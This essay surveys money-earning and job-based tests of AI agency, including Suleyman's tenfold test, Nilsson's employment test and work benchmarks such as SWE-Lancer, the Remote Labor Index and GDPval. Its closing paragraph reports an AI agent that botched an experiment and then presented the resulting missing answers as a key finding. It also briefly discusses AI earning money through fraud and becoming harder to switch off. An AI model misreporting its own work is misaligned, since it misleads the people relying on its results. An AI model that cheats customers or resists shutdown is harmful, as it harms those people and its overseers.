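# Economic tests of AI agency, such as turning $100,000 into $1 million

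## What a money-earning test of AI measures

A money-earning test judges an AI system by how much money it gains. Testers give the system a sum of money, a shop or a trading account, let it work for a while, and then count the money it has. The best-known version comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, who proposed in 2023 that an AI should have to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Others have proposed alternative economic measures, and companies and researchers have since had AI systems run real shops, trading accounts and fundraising drives.

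Money-earning tests are attractive partly because the result is a bank balance, which no panel of judges needs to grade. It is less clear what the balance is evidence of, and much of the argument about these tests is over that question.

### AI agents

The systems that take these tests are mostly AI agents, a term with no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion back to the 1970s and point out that even the leading companies stress different things. OpenAI's definition focuses on the user, for whom the system independently gets tasks done, while Anthropic's focuses on the model's control over its own process and tool use. For money tests, it is enough to define an AI agent roughly as an AI model with tools (a browser, email, a payment card, a trading account) that takes many steps towards a goal without someone prompting each one.

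The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to write replies. It can only produce text, so ordinary software runs it in a loop. The software shows the model its goal and current situation, such as a new message from a supplier, and the model replies with a decision. If the decision requires an action, the model writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the details, such as an email's text and recipient or the invoice to pay. The software carries out the call and adds the result to what the model reads next. The loop repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of time or money.

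A long run repeats this loop many times. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that ran a small iPhone app for 24 hours. It made 1,129 tool calls, about one every 77 seconds, and 908 of them were typed commands to the computer it was working on. A mistake in one step becomes part of what the model reads in the next, so a run this long requires more than the ability to answer a single question well.

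### From talking to doing

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test based on conversation. In the original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man pretends to be a woman. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Chatbots now write fluently enough to win at least some versions of this game, but winning reveals little about whether they can complete a piece of work, so people looked for tests that require action.

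Researchers dispute how thoroughly chatbots have passed the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a particular sort of person, as the human 73% of the time. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) removed the time limit, and across 37 games only one participant mistook the model for the human. They used the older GPT-4-Turbo, though, so the result doesn't show how a newer model would do with unlimited time.

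In Jones and Bergen's Turing test experiments, ELIZA, a 1960s program that answers with canned phrases, passed as human 23% of the time. GPT-4o, a modern model, managed 21% when it wasn't given a persona to play. A test that scores these two about equally is mostly measuring conversational manner. Communications of the ACM reported that speakers at a Royal Society meeting in October 2025 wanted to retire the test for much the same reason, because people are too easy to fool.

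Suleyman had already made this point in 2023, when he told Bloomberg that the Turing test "doesn't tell us anything about what the system can do or understand" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). At the start of 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed another replacement, the "Turing-AGI Test", in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can, though definitions differ. Getting a customer to pay is harder than winning a stranger's good opinion in a five-minute chat, but an AI could still do it by deceit.

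### Counting the money

Suppose a market stall opens with $1,000, sells $3,000 of goods over the summer, and closes with $1,200 in cash, no leftover stock and no debts.

The $1,000 is the stall's *seed capital*, the money and other resources it has at the start. The $3,000 is its *revenue*, everything customers paid before any costs come off. Stock, pitch fees and wages came to $2,800, which leaves a *net profit* (income minus all costs) of $200. The *return multiple* compares the end with the beginning:

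return multiple = final net worth ÷ seed capital = $1,200 ÷ $1,000 = 1.2

So the multiple is 1.2, not 3. Saying that the stall "turned $1,000 into $3,000" would confuse its sales with the money it had left. This mistake is easy to make with online businesses, where the sales figure is often the first one on the screen.

The gap grows with the target. A *tenfold test* demands ten times the starting sum within a stated time. To pass one, the stall would have to end with $10,000, a net profit of $9,000. At its actual margin of about 6.7 cents per dollar of sales, it would need to sell $135,000 of goods.

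"All costs" also has to include the value of help and resources that nobody charged for. If a friend minded the stall for 20 hours as a favour, and a hired hand would have charged $15 an hour, the stall's $200 profit becomes a $100 loss. AI agents tend to get a lot for free. The agent at Bottleneck Labs started with $350 in its accounts, but it also had a working app with 61 users, its own computer and unlimited free use of the model, which read 320.7 million tokens (short chunks of text) during the day. The agent finished with $250.50, a cash loss of $99.50 and a return multiple of about 0.72. The company's own headline puts the loss at $447, which is more than all the cash the agent ever had, so that figure must include something besides the accounts. Both figures can be honest, but comparing one experiment's cash figure with another's full-cost figure is uninformative.

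### What a gain might show

An AI system might multiply its money and have accounts that confirm the gain. People have taken results like this to show at least four things: that the system is intelligent, that it has agency (it can carry a goal through many steps), that it produces economic value for others, and that it can manage without people. A system can quite easily have some of these without the others. They usually occur together in a successful human shopkeeper, which is probably why one number looks as if it could stand for all of them.

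The linguistics blog post *Touring the Turing Test again* (Language Log, 2023) objected to Suleyman's game as a test of intelligence because many intelligent and capable people would refuse to play it or would be bad at it. One reader suggested that Einstein would probably fail, but thought the point rather trite. The post also said that when a trading program makes money, we would normally credit the intelligence to its designer.

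Researchers who try to measure intelligence directly tend to leave money out. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) bases its measure on cognitive abilities, and the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) grouped prominent definitions of AGI by what they measure, placing economic substitution (AI replacing paid human labour) in a different family from task performance, psychological test profiles or skill learning. He then tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against each family. The claim held only under the performance family, and he could not judge it under the economic family without evidence about labour. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the verdicts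 are one person's judgement. Even without them, cognitive scores don't show whether AI can replace paid labour, and I see no reason why economic results would be a better guide to cognitive ability.

Making money doesn't always require agency. An index fund, which holds the shares on a published list in set proportions, would turn $100,000 into $1 million in about 34 years at 7% annual growth, with no planning, negotiation or recovery from setbacks. A deadline of months rules this out, so a tenfold test depends heavily on its time limit to measure agency. An agent can also show agency without making money. The Bottleneck Labs agent made legitimate changes to the app's code and spent most of a day looking for a way to reach customers, but it brought in only five new users and no new revenue.

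The balance in a money-earning test measures what the seller captured, not the economic value that others received. A seller who takes payment for a thousand phone cases and never ships them has revenue, low costs and an excellent return multiple, but leaves a thousand people worse off.

Independence is different from agency, though the two are easy to confuse. Lassiter and Bent define goal-directed behaviour as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives, and autonomy as the capacity to operate without outside guidance. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, likewise give autonomy its own scale, alongside performance and generality. A vending machine takes money all night unattended without pursuing any goal, while an agent could do nearly all the work of running a shop and still depend on an owner to correct its prices every evening.

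Human help can also come from the instructions, where it is harder to spot. GPT-4.5's 73% in the Turing test depended on a persona that the researchers wrote for it. Without the persona, its rate fell to 36%, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Bergen commented that the models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. Similarly, if the opening instructions in a money test contain the product idea and the name of a good supplier, whoever wrote them deserves credit for some of the profit.

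Some human involvement is unavoidable for now. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, expected a person to open the bank account, sign the contracts and approve various points. Someone who signs only because the agent legally cannot is a *human proxy*. Someone who changes the agent's decisions or rescues it from a mistake is making an *intervention*, which, unlike a signature, counts against the agent's independence. Approving a decision could be either, depending on whether the person ever refuses.

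### Four uses for an economic test

People who want to judge AI by economic results fall roughly into four camps, and they want the answer for different purposes.

Suleyman and those who share his view measure whether an AI can multiply a sum of money, and they treat success as a simple public sign that AI has entered a new phase. Others count the jobs an AI can do. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed the share of human jobs a machine can do acceptably as a measure of progress and a goal for research, and the test in the later essay *Beyond the Turing Test* is whether an AI can "hold down a job". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists among its definitions of AGI one from a reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which uses $100 billion in total profits as a contract term. Some people treat earnings as a safety threshold to watch for, because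 an AI that can cover its own costs may be harder to switch off. Kenny Easwaran came close to this reading of Suleyman's test in a comment under the Language Log post, where he wrote that anything able to turn $100,000 into $1 million reliably would soon amass a great deal of wealth and power.

Which of the four qualities matters depends on the purpose of the test. Suleyman wants to know what a machine can get done with minimal oversight, which takes agency and a fair amount of independence. He says he isn't asking whether it is "intelligent as such". A jobs measure is meant to capture useful work, so the seller of imaginary phone cases scores nothing on it. Independence matters little for a profit threshold in a contract, because a company with thousands of employees behind its AI can meet it. For someone watching for danger, the fraudulent seller is a valid positive result, because an agent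 that can support itself by cheating strangers is at least as worrying as one that does it by selling them something they want.

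## Suleyman's test of turning $100,000 into $1 million

Bloomberg described Suleyman's test on 20 June 2023, and the book it comes from, *The Coming Wave*, was due on 5 September, according to Language Log. Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI and later became head of Microsoft's AI division, set out the idea himself in MIT Technology Review on 14 July. He has restated the test several times, and the versions differ enough that an agent could pass one and fail another.

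### Why test for money

In 2023 Suleyman thought most of the debate about AI wrongly focused on either the AI already in phones and ChatGPT or on AGI and *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person, which might someday threaten humanity. He expected the systems that would upset economies and politics to arrive well before AGI, so he saw the fixation on AGI as a distraction from them.

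He named this middle stage *artificial capable intelligence* (ACI). P2P Foundation's *Artificial Capable Intelligence* quotes the book's definition of ACI as the point at which AI can achieve "complex goals and tasks with minimal oversight". The same passage places ACI after an AI has passed the modern Turing test and before any system shows runaway superintelligence. ACI is therefore defined both as a general ability and as passing one particular test. The two definitions match only if an AI that can build one business can also do many other things.

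Suleyman wrote that a vast range of business tasks require only a computer, and that most of the world's economic output passes through screens in some way. He argued that an AI that can sell one product using a computer could also hire, lobby or plan for any company, with a small team of human managers to check its work. He also predicted that such AIs would help to win elections, run infrastructure and hack into rivals' systems.

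The test uses money as proof that the AI has acted. GPT-4 could already draft a business strategy in 2023, but a reader's approval would not have shown whether the strategy worked. To earn a million dollars from customers, an AI would need a factory to make the goods, a carrier to deliver them and thousands of strangers to pay for them. Anyone can also understand the result. Suleyman admired the Turing test for giving researchers a target that everybody knew, and he wanted an equally simple replacement.

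Suleyman also meant the test as a warning. In the same article, he wrote that there should be a conversation, and likely a pause, before anyone released a system that could pass it.

### The steps of the 2023 version

The instruction in the July 2023 article was "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting from $100,000.

Suppose the agent decides to sell a folding desk lamp. It would research the lamps already on sale and design a better one. It would then contact factories, negotiate a price and agree a contract. It would also have to arrange delivery, perhaps through a *drop shipper*, a supplier who sends each order straight to the customer so that the seller holds no stock. Finally, it would list the lamp on a shopping site, advertise it and handle the orders. The lamp is an illustration, but Suleyman named each of these stages in the book, the article or a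 September 2023 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours.

The stages depend on each other. If the agent specifies the wrong plug, the factory makes 5,000 lamps with it, and the mistake emerges weeks later when customers ask for refunds. Suleyman thought many of the ingredients for such an agent already existed in 2023, including programs such as AutoGPT that string a language model's tasks together. The missing pieces he listed included *hierarchical planning*, which means splitting a large goal into smaller ones that all serve it. An agent would also need a reliable memory and up-to-date information on components and shipping.

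Suleyman allowed people to do some of the work. The article let them handle signatures and approvals, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours he added registering the company and managing the bank account. He called this proviso "a sort of cheeky addition", but a very significant one, because his forecast of a pass within two years had assumed it. Registering a company is a job for a human proxy, but managing the account is harder to classify, because the person paying the bills could correct the agent's mistakes, for example by refusing to pay for lamps if it ordered far too many.

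Suleyman's views on safety make a pass even harder to interpret. In November 2025 an interviewer asked him whether an AI might find a gap in the market, build a website, launch the advertising and run the business. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), he replied, "It will definitely happen", and added that agents should have limited scope and check in with the people they work for. A developer who follows that advice will make the agent seek human approval more often, and each approval makes a pass weaker evidence of what the agent can do alone.

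### From a retail platform to "legally"

Later versions of the test are shorter. *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, from the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's newsletter Metatrends, quotes Suleyman asking whether an agent with $100,000 can "deliver a 10X return on investment". In January 2026 Suleyman wrote on X: "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* reproduces the post, and Agarwal (2026) reported it on 6 January in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. The post adds the word "legally" and leaves out the retail platform, the time limit of a few months, the product and the human helper.

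That word rules out fraud, which the 2023 instruction did not. But without the retail platform requirement, an agent could also trade shares or, where the law allows, put the whole $100,000 on one long-odds bet, neither of which requires a product, a supplier or a customer.

Suleyman probably didn't mean to change the test. In February 2026 he described it to the Financial Times as taking $100,000, inventing a product, building a business and marketing it, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026). The post on X looks like a shorter version of the same idea, but anyone who wants to claim that an AI has passed can still choose the loosest wording.

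Metatrends claims that an agent called Truth Terminal has already passed the test. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, released it in 2024 to post on X, and the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. The agent then promoted a *meme coin*, a cryptocurrency whose price depends on an internet joke, and the value of its crypto wallet rose at least twentyfold, to more than $1 million. But it had no factory and no retail platform, so it fails the 2023 version of the test. A pass is doubtful even under the looser wording, because the $1 million was the wallet's market value, and selling a large holding in such a coin usually pushes its price down.

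The purpose of the test has shifted along with the wording. In 2023 Suleyman proposed thinking about ACI instead of AGI. He told 80,000 Hours that Inflection was not an AGI company and wasn't trying to build a superintelligence. In January 2024 he still considered the conversation around AGI overblown, according to *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*, a press report from the World Economic Forum. By November 2025 he was leading a new superintelligence team at Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that AI had crossed an inflection point on the way to superintelligence. In his January 2026 post, he called ACI the next big milestone "on our way to AGI".

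Suleyman also now expects a much shorter gap between ACI and AGI. In the 2023 article, he expected ACI to arrive long before AGI. In the February 2026 interview, as summarised by Stellar Moments, he expected an AI to pass the test that year and "professional-grade AGI", able to do most of a professional's daily tasks, to arrive within 12 to 18 months. His original point, that AI can change a great deal without being general, still holds. But his views now lend little support to the claim that AGI is a distraction, and he works for a company that is moving its own products towards agents.

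His forecasts for the test have moved as well. In July 2023 he thought a pass could be as little as two years away. In January 2024 he gave AI five years to create and run its own business. In December 2025 he expected agents to pass within about two years, according to *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), notes on another interview, and two months later he expected it in 2026. He had hedged the first forecast, so he wasn't exactly wrong, but in January 2026, six months after that date, he was still watching for a pass. The test's dollar target at least lets people notice when a forecast date is missed, provided that the terms stay the same.

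### A million dollars of what?

"Make $1 million" could refer to sales, profit or the final balance. Suppose the lamp business keeps 10 cents of every dollar of sales after all its costs, which is a net margin of 10%. The three readings then come out like this:

| Reading of the target | Sales | Net profit | Final balance | Return multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million in sales | $1 million | $100,000 | $200,000 | 2 |
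| $1 million final balance | $9 million | $900,000 | $1 million | 10 |
| $1 million in profit | $10 million | $1 million | $1.1 million | 11 |

The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* and Mantic's prediction market question *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* both took the target to be $1 million in profit. "10X return on investment" might well mean the same, since return on investment is normally the profit divided by the sum invested. But "turn it into $1M" best fits a final balance of $1 million, which the calculations below use. The choice between profit and final balance makes little difference. Counting sales instead makes the test far easier, because the business then needs only a ninth as many sales.

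The test needs separate rules for what counts toward the balance. An agent might finish with $300,000 in cash and a business that might sell for $700,000. Or an investor might put in $500,000 halfway through, which would raise the balance without any sales. Neither the 2023 article nor the 2026 post covers these cases.

### What tenfold growth takes

The test's difficulty depends heavily on the deadline, because with no deadline, $100,000 in an index fund would eventually grow to $1 million. Suleyman's "few months" is vague. The AI commentator Nina Schick made it six months in a 2024 speech, according to Analytics India Magazine's *AI to Generate $1 Million On its Own in 3-5 Years*.

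If the balance grows by the same fraction *g* every month for *n* months, it ends ten times as large when

(1 + *g*)ⁿ = 10, so *g* = 10^(1/*n*) − 1

The required monthly growth rate, *g*, is about 47% for a six-month deadline and 21% for a twelve-month one. A three-month deadline would require about 115%, which means more than doubling the balance every month. On the six-month path, $100,000 grows to roughly $147,000, $215,000, $316,000, $464,000, $681,000 and then $1 million. The balance grows by about $319,000 in the last month, more than in the first three months combined.

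To make a $900,000 profit at a 10% net margin, the agent would need $9 million in sales ($900,000 ÷ 0.10), or about $49,000 a day for six months. At $30 a lamp, that is 300,000 lamps.

It also has to pay for those lamps, and it starts with only $100,000. At a 10% margin, every $90 the business spends comes back as $100. If the agent spends its whole balance, sells everything and collects the money, the balance grows by a factor of 100/90, or about 1.11. It takes about 22 rounds of this to multiply the balance by ten. Six months allows a little over eight days for each round, which is hardly enough time to get goods made and shipped, let alone sold. Higher margins help a lot:

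| Net margin | Sales needed for a $900,000 gain | Rounds needed | Days per round over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9 million | 22 | 8 |
| 20% | $4.5 million | 10 | 18 |
| 30% | $3 million | 6.5 | 28 |
| 50% | $1.8 million | 3.3 | 55 |

These figures leave out tax and assume that the agent reinvests every dollar at the same margin. In real businesses, each new customer usually costs more to reach than the last.

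An agent can avoid some of this arithmetic by using other people's money. A drop shipper may let it collect from the customer before it pays for the goods, and a factory may give it credit. It could also sell something that costs almost nothing to copy, such as an app. A physical shop, like the one in San Francisco that an AI agent later ran with the same $100,000, can do far less of this. So the most promising route to a tenfold return is a hit product with high margins that ties up very little cash. But an agent selling one may skip the factories, contracts and warehouses that made Suleyman's version such a good exercise in planning.

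### Would most people fail?

Hackaday complained that by this measure "most of us aren't intelligent, either". Very few people could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, and nobody concludes that the rest can't plan or act. The natural reply is that passing the test is a sufficient sign of capability but not a necessary one. This fits Suleyman's article, which describes at length what would follow from a pass but never draws a conclusion from a failure. Turing defended his imitation game similarly in 1950. He accepted that a machine might think so differently from us that it played badly, but said this need not trouble anyone if a machine played well.

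The reply works, but it leaves the test without a human standard. In Turing's game, human players provide one by taking part. Suleyman's test has no human players, so there is no human success rate to compare with an agent's unless someone runs a trial that gives a few hundred capable people $100,000 each. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Suleyman for 80,000 Hours, thought a pass would take superhuman performance, at least financially. This is a problem for a test meant to warn people that ACI has arrived, because an AI with the skills of a competent shop manager could replace many shop managers without coming near a tenfold return.

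Other critics disliked the choice of money as the measure. Gizmodo mocked the idea that an AI proves it is smart by getting rich quick, when commerce is a small part of what people understand and do. Suleyman's reply that he isn't testing intelligence is fair, but it is less convincing given his prediction that an AI that passes could achieve "aims of any kind", because he is then treating success in retail as evidence that the AI could succeed at everything else.

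Suleyman has since accepted at least one limit to his test. According to *Moonshots EP 216*, he now thinks AI for science will be harder than the money test because discovery requires new knowledge, whereas business tasks come with plenty of records to learn from and people who can correct the AI. This implies that an agent could pass his test and still be poor at science.

The science fiction writer Tim Maughan objected instead to the values of the people choosing the test. HOLO quotes him telling people to be less scared of language models and more scared of the owners who propose tests like this one. Suleyman's distinction between capability and intelligence doesn't address that objection.

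### Reading the result

A pass on the July 2023 terms would be strong evidence that an agent can take a commercial project from an idea to paid orders, as long as the records show that the agent made the decisions. One success could be largely due to luck, and it would be little evidence of how well the agent does work that has no customers. A pass on the January 2026 terms would be much weaker evidence until someone checked where the money came from, because the agent might have made only one decision in six months, a single lucky trade.

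Failure is harder to interpret. The agent may have lost track of its plans, or it may have planned well but chosen a product that nobody wanted. It may also have run a good business that grew at a normal speed. An agent that had $150,000 after six months and all costs would fail the test, even though most shopkeepers would be very pleased with a 50% return in that time.

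## Jobs instead of profits

An agent that runs a shop competently but fails to turn $100,000 into $1 million has still done work that shop owners pay managers to do. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure the work instead of the profit, to learn how much paid work a machine can do well enough.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson set out this yardstick in a 2005 article called "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!". He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", in which AI programs have to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the passage with his scoring rule:

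progress = jobs that machines can do acceptably ÷ all the jobs on the list

Nilsson took his list of jobs from America's Job Bank, which had more than 1,500 job titles, according to his lecture slides for Stanford students, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008). His sample has 22 titles, and at least eight are plainly manual jobs, such as dishwasher, roofer's helper and farm worker. A program that could do only the work of the financial examiner, the computer programmer, the paralegal, the proofreader and the geographer would score 5 out of 22, or 23%. Each title counts once, so the geographer adds as much to the score as the retail salesperson would, although there are far more salespeople. Weighting the jobs by wages or by number of workers would give a different score.

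Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He replied by asking what they thought "human-level" meant, since people do all of those jobs. But no single person can do all 22, so the employment test compares a machine with a whole workforce. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the test a bit "unfair" for this reason in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013). He still thought an AI with a perfect memory and no need for sleep could learn the jobs one after another.

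Later in the article, as MIRI points out, Nilsson relaxed the test so that machines only need to be able to do a job, whether or not anyone uses them for it. One of his reasons was that many jobs disappear on their own, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. Employment statistics can't show whether a machine passes this relaxed test. A shop may keep its human staff because customers like them, and a factory may lay people off because demand fell. To find out whether a machine can do a job, someone has to give it the work and check the results.

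Nilsson wanted to reach a high score with "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach any of thousands of jobs, rather than with special-purpose systems, whose builders have to start again for each job. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes him and gives the example of Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. Moving Watson to insurance or call-centre work would have taken significant reprogramming, which the paper compares to performing brain surgery on a person before every new kind of task. But a thousand narrow programs could score as high on Nilsson's fraction as one teachable system, so a tester who cares about generality also has to look at how the machine learned each job.

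Nilsson treated automation as a goal for research as well as a measure, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) objected to the goal. He warned of a "Turing Trap", in which machines that replace workers they could have helped might concentrate wealth and power and leave everyone else with no way to improve their position. Nilsson came to share some of this worry, and in *The Future of Work* he named AI's effect on employment as his own concern. These concerns are a good reason not to treat a rising score as purely good news, though they don't make the fraction a worse measure.

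### Which work, how good and at what cost

Several groups took up Nilsson's idea before language models could do much paid work, and each changed the terms.

Adams and colleagues, who met at a 2009 workshop to draw up a roadmap to AGI, adopted his goal because they thought human intelligence was too varied for any fine-grained measure. However, their milestones followed child development rather than a list of jobs. They also set conditions for test environments, including that the AI should exist for a long time and that other agents should affect how well it does. Most real jobs meet both conditions.

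Muehlhauser listed four possible tests of AGI in what he took to be increasing order of difficulty: fooling half the judges in a 30-minute conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, earning a university degree, and passing Nilsson's test, which Muehlhauser favoured. The coffee test now looks harder than the degree. Language models can pass degree-level exams, as Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* notes, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving cars the notable exception. A stranger's kitchen is an unstructured environment, and making coffee there is only a small part of the work of a housekeeper, one of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

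To make the employment test practical, Muehlhauser suggested a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis explained in a chapter for the OECD that such exams can mislead because they are meant to tell human candidates apart or to check that a human is fit for a role. Practically every adult knows that a child may run after a ball that rolls into the road, so a driving examiner doesn't check for this knowledge, and an AI could pass without it.

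In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described two jobs in detail. The first is for an elder-care robot that lives with one person for ten or twenty years. It has to recognise the family, lift a frail body safely and decide when to tell the children something their father asked it to keep quiet. The second is for a planner without a body, which has to design a hospital's dialysis ward as though nobody had ever built one, while clients question its choices and change their requirements. Brooks thought that most human occupations are about as subtle as these two, so an AI that did either job well would have shown broad competence. He examined each job far more thoroughly than a checklist of 1,500 jobs would, but two jobs are a very small sample.

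Surveys of AI researchers needed a definition short enough to fit into a question. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled researchers in 2012 and 2013, they defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Katja Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which required unaided machines to accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two answers should be close. But in the 2023 round of the survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Either respondents think a job is much more than its tasks, or small changes in wording move forecasts by decades.

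OpenAI's Charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify whether "most" refers to job titles, hours or wages, and a reported contract with Microsoft later used a sum of profit instead. The definitions differ on three points:

| Definition | Physical work | Quality required | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test, 2005 | Included | Acceptable | No condition |
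| Elder-care robot, 2018 | Included | As good as a person | No condition |
| Dialysis-ward planner, 2018 | Not needed | As good as a person | No condition |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–13 | Included where a profession needs it | At least that of a typical human | No condition |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, 2016 onwards | Included | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
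| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Not specified | Better than humans | Not specified |

Most of these tests omit cost, which matters a great deal to an employer. An AI that uses $5,000 of computing to draft a perfect contract passes any test that sets no cost condition, even if a lawyer charges $800 for the same work.

### Putting a price on the work

Since 2025, researchers have tested AI on samples of paid work, usually listed with the price a client paid for each project. They score the AI by either the share of projects it completes successfully or the total price of those projects.

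OpenAI's *SWE-Lancer*, by Samuel Miserendino and colleagues (2025), tests AI models on more than 1,400 freelance software tasks that clients had posted on Upwork. The tasks paid $1 million in total, from $50 for a small bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. In the engineering tasks, the AI changes the code and automated tests check whether the software works as a user would expect. In the management tasks, it chooses between rival proposals, and its choice counts as correct if it matches the original manager's. Human freelancers had already done the work, so the models' earnings are hypothetical. At launch in February 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned $208,050 of the $500,800 available in the public part. By early 2026, OpenAI reported that its coding models solved roughly 80% of the public engineering tasks.

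Software suits this kind of test because other software can check it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader range of work, including architecture, product design, animation and music. It contains 240 projects, mostly from Upwork freelancers, each with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. The projects took people 29 hours on average, and together they are worth $143,991.

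In the Remote Labor Index (RLI), three human judges compare each piece of the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects where they decide that the AI's work is at least as good. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. High agreement is weaker evidence of reliability when nearly everything fails, because two judges who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

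The best agent at the October 2025 launch had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects in 240. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had finished, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

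Better models account for only part of the rise. The first agents had an hour and up to $30 of computing per project. The later ones had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 to $150, better software and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. The evaluators changed these things and the models at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The generous set-up is still the fairer test, because a client wouldn't insist on getting the work within an hour.

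GDPval, also from OpenAI, tests AI on tasks from people's jobs. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US output and picked 44 occupations in them that people do largely on a computer. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment firm has to prepare a quote for a customer. The tasks take people seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's result with a human professional's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie.

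When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model won or tied on just under half of the tasks. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Several generations of models have appeared since, so that figure is probably out of date.

| | SWE-Lancer | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Freelance software | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | Office tasks from 44 occupations |
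| Origin | Real paid jobs | Mostly real paid jobs | Written by experts |
| Grading | Automated tests, or the manager's original choice | Human judges | Human experts |
| Best score at launch in 2025 | $208,050 of $500,800 | 2.5% | Just under 50% |
| Later score | Roughly 80% of public engineering tasks, early 2026 | 15.8%, mid-2026 | 74%, February 2026 |

In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval but about 4% on the RLI, though both tests measure how well AI does valuable computer work. Brand and Burnham attribute the gap to longer projects and to AI models' weakness with images, sound and 3D. Project length is probably the weaker explanation, because the Center for AI Safety later found that success on the RLI doesn't fall as projects take humans longer. Whatever the reason, a score depends heavily on who chose the tasks. Neither score measures Nilsson's fraction of all jobs, because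 the RLI covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and both tests leave out manual work.

### Who decides that the work is good enough

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent that opened and inspected the files. It tuned the agent on older models until its overall pass rate matched the human one, then applied it to newer models. The agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress, but it was useless for estimating how much work AI can do.

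One RLI project required a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was a crude, untextured shape. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. Clients who don't know how to open it might well pay for the picture, so real sales aren't a perfect check on quality either.

Employers can judge AI work by the standard they set for their own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) applied this test to tasks such as graphic design and research planning at Epoch AI, a research organisation. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on Epoch's checklists. The paper still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models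 it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

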